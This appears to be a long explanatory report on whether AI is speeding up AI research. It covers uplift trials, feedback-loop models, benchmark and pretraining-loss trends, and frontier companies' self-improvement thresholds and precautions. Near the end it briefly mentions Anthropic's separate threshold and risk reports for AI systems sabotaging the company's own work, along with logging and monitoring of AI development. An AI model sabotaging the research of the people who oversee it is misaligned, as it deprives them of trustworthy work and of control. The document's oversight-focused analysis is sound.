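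Real growth can't become infinite, so the simulation mainly indicates that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns within a few years. It also starts from full automation of software research, which is far beyond a 2x uplift. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The result is compatible with Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.32 because that figure assumes fixed compute, whereas in the simulation higher output funds more research and several fields improve each other.

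Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops with the best odds are also likely to be slower, since companies have to build factories and data centres. Local opposition can delay them further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop where experts reached no consensus on whether more automation would speed up AI progress.

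### How much progress could fit into a year

Even a loop that eventually fades could produce a lot of progress first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much would happen in the fastest year after AI has fully automated AI research. Like Forethought's interviews with five researchers, it assumes an AI company with 900 times as much research labour. Unlike the interviews, it also assumes that compute stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

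The answer depends mainly on three quantities, and Forethought ran many simulations with values drawn from a range for each:

- When automation begins, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- Returns to research, adjusted for fixed compute and for AI researchers getting smarter, are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

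The simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, with both software and compute growing. Forethought assumes software supplied half of that progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

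These probabilities are surprisingly weak evidence of whether the loop sustains itself. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed there, three years of progress would fit into one. Forethought's range for the initial speedup gives about a 60% chance of at least 6x and a 17% chance of at least 20x, the speed needed to fit ten years into one. In the simulations, feedback makes some years faster and others slower, but the two probabilities would be almost the same if progress held steady after the initial jump.

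The estimate of the initial speedup is based largely on judgement. The five researchers' overall estimates had a geometric mean of about 5x, which Forethought converts to 10x for software alone. Another approach, based on researchers' guesses that they would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, gave 21x. Forethought has little confidence in its specific numbers. Its estimate also begins after full automation, so it doesn't cover how long companies would take to get there from current levels of uplift.

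### Repeating trials on successive models

An uplift trial measures only part of AI's effect on research labour, which is one link in the loop, and only at one level of capability. Suppose two companies each find an uplift of 2x from their current model, but the previous model gave 1.9x at the first company and 1.4x at the second. The loop is probably much stronger at the second company, but a trial of the current model alone would not show this difference.

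Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was a small trial of this kind. To turn its 1.8x speedup into a gain per point, researchers would divide the logarithm of 1.8 by the difference between the two models' scores on the index. A four-point difference would mean a gain of 16% per point on that task, and an eight-point difference would mean 8%.

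A series of such trials would show whether the gain per point is rising. The uplifts in this table are invented, and the last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

| Model | Points above the first model | Uplift over no AI | Rise in uplift per point | Rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.2x | – | – |
| Second | 5 | 1.5x | 5% | 2% |
| Third | 10 | 2.25x | 8% | 5% |
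| Fourth | 15 | 4x | 12% | 7% |

Uplift more than triples here, but the loop stays below the 15% threshold throughout. Because the gain per point keeps rising, a forecaster would still have good reason to expect a stronger loop with the next few models. The forecaster would also need up-to-date estimates of the other two links, which an uplift trial doesn't measure, and of the labour exponent, which could fall if experiment compute became scarcer.

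Uplift is hard to compare between models with similar scores. Researchers would need about 115 tasks to tell whether uplift rises by 15% or 8% per point if the models were five points apart and the results were as noisy as in METR's early-2025 trial. They would need about 2,900 tasks if the models were one point apart, like Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A company would learn more from comparing each new model with one from a year earlier than from testing every small release, as long as it kept the older model available.

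## Checking the estimate against observed AI progress

If AI makes researchers much more productive and this speeds up research overall, AI models should be improving faster than they used to. An uplift of 1.5x to 2.5x seemed plausible at Anthropic in spring 2026. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make overall progress about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If progress had not sped up at all, either the uplift estimate would be too high or a shortage of chips would have kept most of the productivity gain from speeding up progress.

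Inputs other than AI assistance can also speed up progress. AI companies have added chips and staff every year, and steady growth in both has produced roughly steady progress because improvements get harder to find. Growth in chips and staff can therefore explain an acceleration only if that growth has sped up. Suppose a capability score rises by 15 points a year, with ten points from better algorithms and five from larger training runs. If training compute starts growing twice as fast, larger training runs add ten points a year instead of five. The score then rises by 20 points a year, which is 1.33 times as fast, without any help from AI.

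### Why the evidence arrives late

If engineers start using a new coding agent in January, the first model to benefit might come out in the autumn. The engineers first spend some months using the agent to test ideas. The company then puts the best ideas into a large training run, which takes three to four months according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The model then goes through more training and safety tests before release.

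It then takes several models to distinguish faster progress from one unusually good model. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 on its capabilities index, with a range of about 153 to 157. If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, a model released two months later would be only 2.5 points above the old trend, which is close to the error in a single score. After six months the gap would be 7.5 points. When a break in the trend becomes convincing, it may therefore reflect the uplift from a year earlier.

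There is also no control group. If a new training method, a larger model and better coding agents all arrive within half a year, the scores show only their combined effect.

### Reasoning models and the first acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April, examined four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people if a model succeeds at it half the time
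- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On the first three measures, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

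WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training had not focused on. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

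Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when coding tools were weaker than the ones that slowed developers down in METR's first trial. Uplift therefore probably contributed little to this acceleration. When people find a better way to train models, AI progress can become two or three times as fast, at least on these tasks.

### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered several explanations, including that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast, which would be the start of a feedback loop. He doubted this explanation but did not rule it out.

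Anthropic did not credit AI either, saying in the model's system card that the gains it could identify came from human research. It also argued that the 4x uplift its staff reported was far too small to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt objected to this second argument because he thinks a true 4x uplift would nearly double the pace.

4x is the wrong figure for explaining the jump because it describes how much the finished Mythos Preview helped people. They developed the methods that produced it when they had only older models, which presumably helped less.

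Anthropic's statement about human research is better evidence, but it concerns who had the ideas rather than how quickly those ideas could be tested. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for improving training and, without AI, would test five this quarter and five the next. If an agent writes the code, she can test all ten this quarter, and she finds that the eighth works. Anthropic would correctly credit her with the discovery, but AI would have brought it forward by up to three months. Many small savings like this could speed up progress without producing any gain that people would attribute to AI.

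A larger model could also have caused a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) treats Mythos as a bigger family of models than Opus. If each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points on Epoch's index, and Anthropic had used four times as much, the score would have risen by about nine points. That is about seven months of progress at 15 points a year, and the old pace would resume after the jump.

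However, Anthropic's training runs may be smaller than outsiders assumed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and often far less. He did not say whether Mythos Preview was one of them.

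Unreleased models give some evidence on whether the faster pace continued after the jump. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could fit the data from public models alone. He thinks the internal models in METR's assessment of Anthropic rule that out, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits the data quite well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before.

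### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. But METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, one of the main alternative explanations to AI assistance.

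METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace has been fairly constant since then, the balance of causes must have changed. Suppose progress has run at 1.9 times the old pace throughout, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounted for a third of that increase in late 2025 and accounts for 80% now, the contribution from other factors must have fallen from 0.6 to 0.18. That is possible, since a new training method may bring its easiest gains first, but benchmark scores cannot show whether it happened.

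nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, has a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. This could be the same improvement reaching Anthropic later. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling across the industry, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

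METR's own results give this objection some support, since the acceleration was only 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also saw redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but much of it was ambiguous, so the full version might not settle the dispute. Anthropic's private estimate from August was similar to METR's. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it was just below 2x and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low.

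### What pretraining loss measures

Benchmark scores combine the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning. Pretraining loss measures only the effect of pretraining, by testing how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and researchers look up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next one. They do this for every token (a word or piece of a word), take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. With n tokens, and p as the probability the model gave to each correct token:

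loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models on its own code, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls this measure log-perplexity and proposes that AI developers use it to compare their progress.

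overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's released models over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

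### Why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly

**Compute and delayed research.** gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it previously could not exploit. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but prefers it until someone offers a better explanation.

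As a rough check, METR's fitted rates imply that loss fell by about 0.044 from early 2024 to early 2026, then by another 0.117 over the next nine months, which is 7.1 times the earlier rate. Averaged over the whole 2.75 years, loss fell by 0.06 a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate. That average is also slower than the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when loss fell by 0.08 within about a year. Much of the sevenfold increase could therefore be delayed progress arriving all at once.

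Better training text may have contributed too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Measured by benchmark scores, better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. These results may not hold for frontier models. OpenAI's test text is code, so adding code to the training data could lower the loss without helping the model as much elsewhere.

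**Algorithms and AI assistance.** Better algorithms are another likely cause, but we can't tell from the loss record whether people or AI found them. Pachocki compared pretraining with mathematics and wrote that a "similar avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He apparently doesn't think the 2026 improvement was already that avalanche. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of more efficient ones.

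The measurement may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the fact that models from GPT-4o onwards split text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

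Loss is also a poor guide to capability when companies improve their models after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 have about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although the models became far more capable.

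The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but capability scores stayed on their existing trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Whatever the reason, the sevenfold figure does not mean that AI progress accelerated sevenfold.

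Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasises that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's progress therefore had not stalled by the end of the year, but one more strong model doesn't show what caused that progress.

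### Public discoveries

If AI speeds up research, people should be making more discoveries. METR's August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, using January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

The clearest acceleration was in finding software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was reporting vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly, so the increase in discoveries probably overstates how much their total importance has grown.

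Mathematics also seemed to speed up, though METR found this harder to measure. Combinatorics papers on a large preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper reports a discovery. AI had helped solve three problems from established lists in 2026, including one half of a two-part problem. METR considered this weak evidence of an acceleration.

METR examined seven long-running optimisation series and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and AI had supplied only a small share of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun. These findings surprised METR because one team had reported in January that AI beat the best known result for all five optimisation problems it tried.

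Optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research, so this result is evidence against a very large speedup in the search for better algorithms. But AI companies have a strong incentive to keep cheaper training methods secret, and METR thinks they could be making such discoveries faster than public records show. People may also have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on improving Stockfish.

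### Why mathematics is a poor guide to AI research

By November, OpenAI was describing one model's results in mathematics as groundbreaking, overfeed.news reported. Some of this work seems to need little mathematical guidance from people. METR quotes Anthropic's account of its result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In that account, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that such accounts can obscure the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

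Success in mathematics still doesn't measure the speed of AI research. A proof has to work only once, and a computer can check it with little compute, so a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Testing an idea for training a model takes a lot of compute, and the results are noisy and may not hold at a larger scale. The idea also has to work alongside all the other methods in the same training run.

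A major theoretical result may also have little practical use. Suppose an AI proved that a problem thought to need about n² steps, where n is the size of the input, can be solved in n^1.999 steps. Theorists might find this very important, but for a billion items it would save only about 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. However, a model that makes its own mathematical choices is doing more than carrying out other people's ideas, and some of that ability may help it design better training algorithms.

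### What a 1.5x speedup could explain

Suppose AI now makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and had no effect during the earlier period. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was then, it has increased by 0.9 times the old pace. AI accounts for 0.5 of that 0.9, or 56%. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates of the acceleration, and for an AI speedup of only 1.2x.

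| Observed change | Acceleration | Share explained by a 1.5x speedup | Share explained by a 1.2x speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores, all developers (METR) | 1.4x | All of it, and more | 50% |
| Anthropic's scores, apart from a jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.63x | 79% | 32% |
| Anthropic's scores (METR) | 1.9x | 56% | 22% |
| Upper end of METR's interval for Anthropic | 2.8x | 28% | 11% |
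| OpenAI's pretraining loss, spread over 2.75 years | 2.7x | 29% | 12% |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 | 7.1x | 8% | 3% |

The rows for loss are only illustrative, because Greenblatt's formula is about capability in general. The first row also compares a speedup within one company with the pace of the whole industry.

AI's share of the acceleration would be smaller if AI had already helped during the earlier period. If AI sped up progress by 1.1x then and 1.5x now, the change due to AI is 1.5/1.1, or 1.36x. That would account for 40% of a 1.9x acceleration instead of 56%.

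In Greenblatt's formula, an overall speedup of 1.5x requires a researcher uplift of about 2.8x. For AI to account for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, as METR guesses, the overall speedup would have to be 1.72x, which requires an uplift of about 3.8x. Both uplifts are above the 1.5x to 2.5x range that seemed plausible for spring 2026. An uplift in that range would explain roughly a fifth to a half of the acceleration.

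Newer models have probably raised uplift since the spring, which would reduce this gap. But the models METR assessed in October came mostly from research done months earlier, so the rise may have come too late to matter much. Either uplift was already higher in the spring, or it speeds up progress more than Greenblatt assumes, or other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

The trend is better at ruling out very high uplifts. In Greenblatt's formula, a 10x uplift would make overall progress 2.7 times as fast, which is close to the top of METR's interval even if nothing else had sped progress up. That would be hard to reconcile with the benchmark scores unless compute limits research much more than Greenblatt assumes, or the uplift is too recent to have affected the scores. The scores would be compatible with almost no uplift if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's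 acceleration came from reinforcement learning.

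## Using uplift figures in safety decisions

AI companies track how much AI speeds up their research partly because their safety policies depend on it. If models improve much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, leaving companies less time to test each model and build protections. Companies therefore set thresholds in advance for how much AI speeds up AI research, and plan stronger precautions for when those thresholds are crossed.

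### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is the probable cause.

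For the acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without such help. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models. The doubling must also be plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

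Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. If progress were twice as fast, two such years would fit into one, for an 81-fold increase. Anthropic notes that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic has clarified the threshold twice this year. In February, the threshold was compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that this meant progress in AI capabilities, though people could have read it as doubling researchers' productivity. The July revision covers a case where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or slowing. For example, AI might double the pace while improvements become twice as hard to find. Anthropic would not count this as crossing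 the threshold, because the two effects could keep cancelling out.

An uplift trial could therefore correctly find a very large effect at a company that is still below the threshold. Such a company would still rely heavily on AI for its research, but Anthropic has a separate threshold for the risk that widely used AI systems sabotage its work. Uplift figures mainly help to establish whether AI caused an acceleration already seen in other data.

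Once its models cross the research threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and systematically test its models' behaviour. If a risk report on these models has significant redactions, Anthropic must also get an outside review of it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it has committed to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

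### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

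The High level is about research labour, so a trial or a good survey could test it fairly directly. Adding an engineer for every researcher is roughly like doubling the research staff. Greenblatt and Lifland used a power of 0.7 for moderate growth in headcount, so doubling the staff would correspond to a researcher uplift of about 1.6x (2^0.7).

The Critical level, like Anthropic's threshold, is about the pace of progress, but it requires a fivefold acceleration instead of a doubling. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would take an uplift of about 34x, compared with 5.3x for a doubling. In his Redwood Research post, he warns that the true relationship might be quite different for very large increases, and he is more comfortable with the formula below about 30x.

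### What the companies have concluded about their models

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of its threshold. But it also said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise let it take a precaution without first settling how much AI was speeding up its research.

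METR did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey of 16 staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview again put the model below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". This conclusion depended on Anthropic's view that AI had not caused the model's above-trend improvement.

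By August, the estimates were close to the 2x threshold. Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup of its research below 2x, but according to Brinsa, the private version was less definite and included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

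METR's own estimate of 1.9x is also too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's definition requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which isn't necessarily Anthropic's fastest period of progress without much help from AI.

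OpenAI's published figures on its agents fit the High level better than the Critical one. The agents did a lot of work but often needed human help with longer tasks, so they were more like a team of assistants than a superhuman scientist. In a July note on the economics of self-improvement, two METR researchers list OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card among useful recent data releases, but say the companies could publish much more.

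### One survey result on both sides of the line

Anthropic's threshold is about overall progress, but much of the available evidence is about how productive staff feel. Suppose a company surveys its researchers and the median reported uplift is 6x. The table shows three ways to convert this figure into overall progress, all using Greenblatt's assumption that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms.

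| Conversion | Overall speedup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's preferred labour exponent, 0.55 | 2.1x | Above the line |
| A labour exponent of 0.25, which roughly fits Anthropic's claim that doubling progress takes an uplift of about 40x | 1.4x | Below the line |
| An exponent of 0.55, after dividing the survey answer by 1.5 because people overestimate their speedup | 1.75x | Below the line |

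A company that chose its conversion after seeing the survey results could get whichever figure it preferred, and it would have a commercial reason to prefer a lower one. It could avoid this by publishing the conversion beforehand, along with the survey result that would count as crossing the threshold.

Even a 2.1x speedup might not be enough under Anthropic's current wording. The formula compares today's progress with what today's progress would be without AI. If progress without AI would now be 20% slower than in the past, a 2.1x speedup would mean the company was improving its models only about 1.7 times as fast as before.

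Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions. One option would be a threshold for uplift itself, such as 3x on a specified survey of managers. The survey answers could still be inaccurate, but the company wouldn't need to estimate the pace of AI progress from them.

### What outside researchers ask companies to publish

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt asked companies to publish the exact wording of their staff surveys. He also asked them to publish their official estimate of uplift and the estimates of senior figures such as Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, using a precisely defined measure. He wants companies to explain their reasons, even if they have to redact some of them. If a company thinks its survey was low-effort, he wants it to say so or leave the survey out.

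He thinks this disagreement is unusually practical to resolve, because better measurements of uplift could change his forecasts and, he guesses, those of some people at Anthropic.

METR advises companies to ask enough managers or productivity researchers about the value of people's work. Its own survey defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". METR would shorten that survey, because many participants got tired of it, and would also like to ask employers what they would need in return for giving up AI tools. Running the same survey inside several AI companies would make it easier to tell real differences in uplift from differences caused by how the questions are worded.

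The economics paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which first appeared in July, includes a wish list of data that companies can measure and feasibly share. Their requests, such as the randomised trial of extra capability and the questions for research managers, concern the feedback loop more than the current level of uplift.

Several other company records would help outsiders to check an estimate of uplift and convert it into a pace of progress:

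| What a company could publish | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Survey wording and the full range of answers | Which kind of uplift staff had in mind, and how much they disagreed |
| Managers' estimates of their teams' output | Whether staff overrate their own gains |
| Share of research time spent coding, before and after agents | How much extra code could raise researchers' productivity |
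| Code output adjusted for length and usefulness | How much of the increase in code is real |
| Experiment compute per researcher, after subtracting what agents use | Whether researchers have enough chips to test their extra ideas |

Compute per researcher is probably the most sensitive of these. A company could publish only the percentage change since 2024, which would be enough for most of the calculations.

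Another option is to show outsiders the data without publishing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, as one of five principles for AI legislation. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Its policy on outside review of risk reports is weaker, because review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it. Outsiders are most useful before then, while the company is still deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

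### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. It begins after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier" and covers research aimed at making future models more capable. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026), Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

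Because the wait applies to every such model, Anthropic doesn't have to estimate uplift before acting, but the uplift still determines how much the wait slows progress. Suppose AI already makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast, and a new model would raise this to 1.5 times. Using the old model for another 14 days would then set the company back about one day, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back four to six days. If the new model instead raised the speedup from 1.5 times to 3 times, even the 14-day wait would set it back a week.

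Amodei argues that a limited delay is still enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

The wait could also help measure uplift, since capabilities researchers have to work with an older model for two weeks while a better one exists. Comparing their output before and after the wait would be unreliable, because they might save tasks for the new model or receive new chips in the same month. If safety researchers are allowed to use the new model immediately, they could serve as a comparison group. Suppose safety researchers' output rises by 15% during the wait and capabilities researchers' output rises by 2%. The new model's uplift over the old one would then be about 1.13x (1.15/1.02), provided that it helps both kinds of research equally and nothing else affected the two groups differently.

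To make this comparison, Anthropic would have to record several things for each team:

- which model people used on each project, including any exceptions to the wait
- the value of the team's results before, during and after the wait, as judged by people who don't know which model it used
- hours of active work and the amount of experiment compute
- the tasks the team had planned before the new model was ready, to reveal any that people postponed

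Two weeks is short for research, and safety teams may use AI differently from capabilities teams. Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of its capabilities teams to wait 28 days instead of 14. Every team would still wait at least the minimum 14 days, and in the third and fourth weeks the company could compare similar teams with and without the new model. As in the phased rollout described earlier, a trial with 24 teams and one model could detect only an uplift of about 1.4x or more. Combining results from four models would lower this threshold to about 1.2x, if each model added a similar uplift.

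### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

A company also has to decide how much to prepare for accelerations much larger than a doubling. In August 2025, METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a report on a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events in general.

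The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a company trains a model with twice the compute and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median answer was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a threefold acceleration would mean 729-fold growth in a year.

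Participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached various milestones. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, since many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

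METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small and did not represent AI experts in general. Some participants seem to have interpreted the questions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also predate Claude Mythos Preview and the evidence that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, so the same people might give quite different answers now.

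The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Two people could therefore agree on how much AI is speeding up AI research and still disagree about how strong a company's precautions should be.
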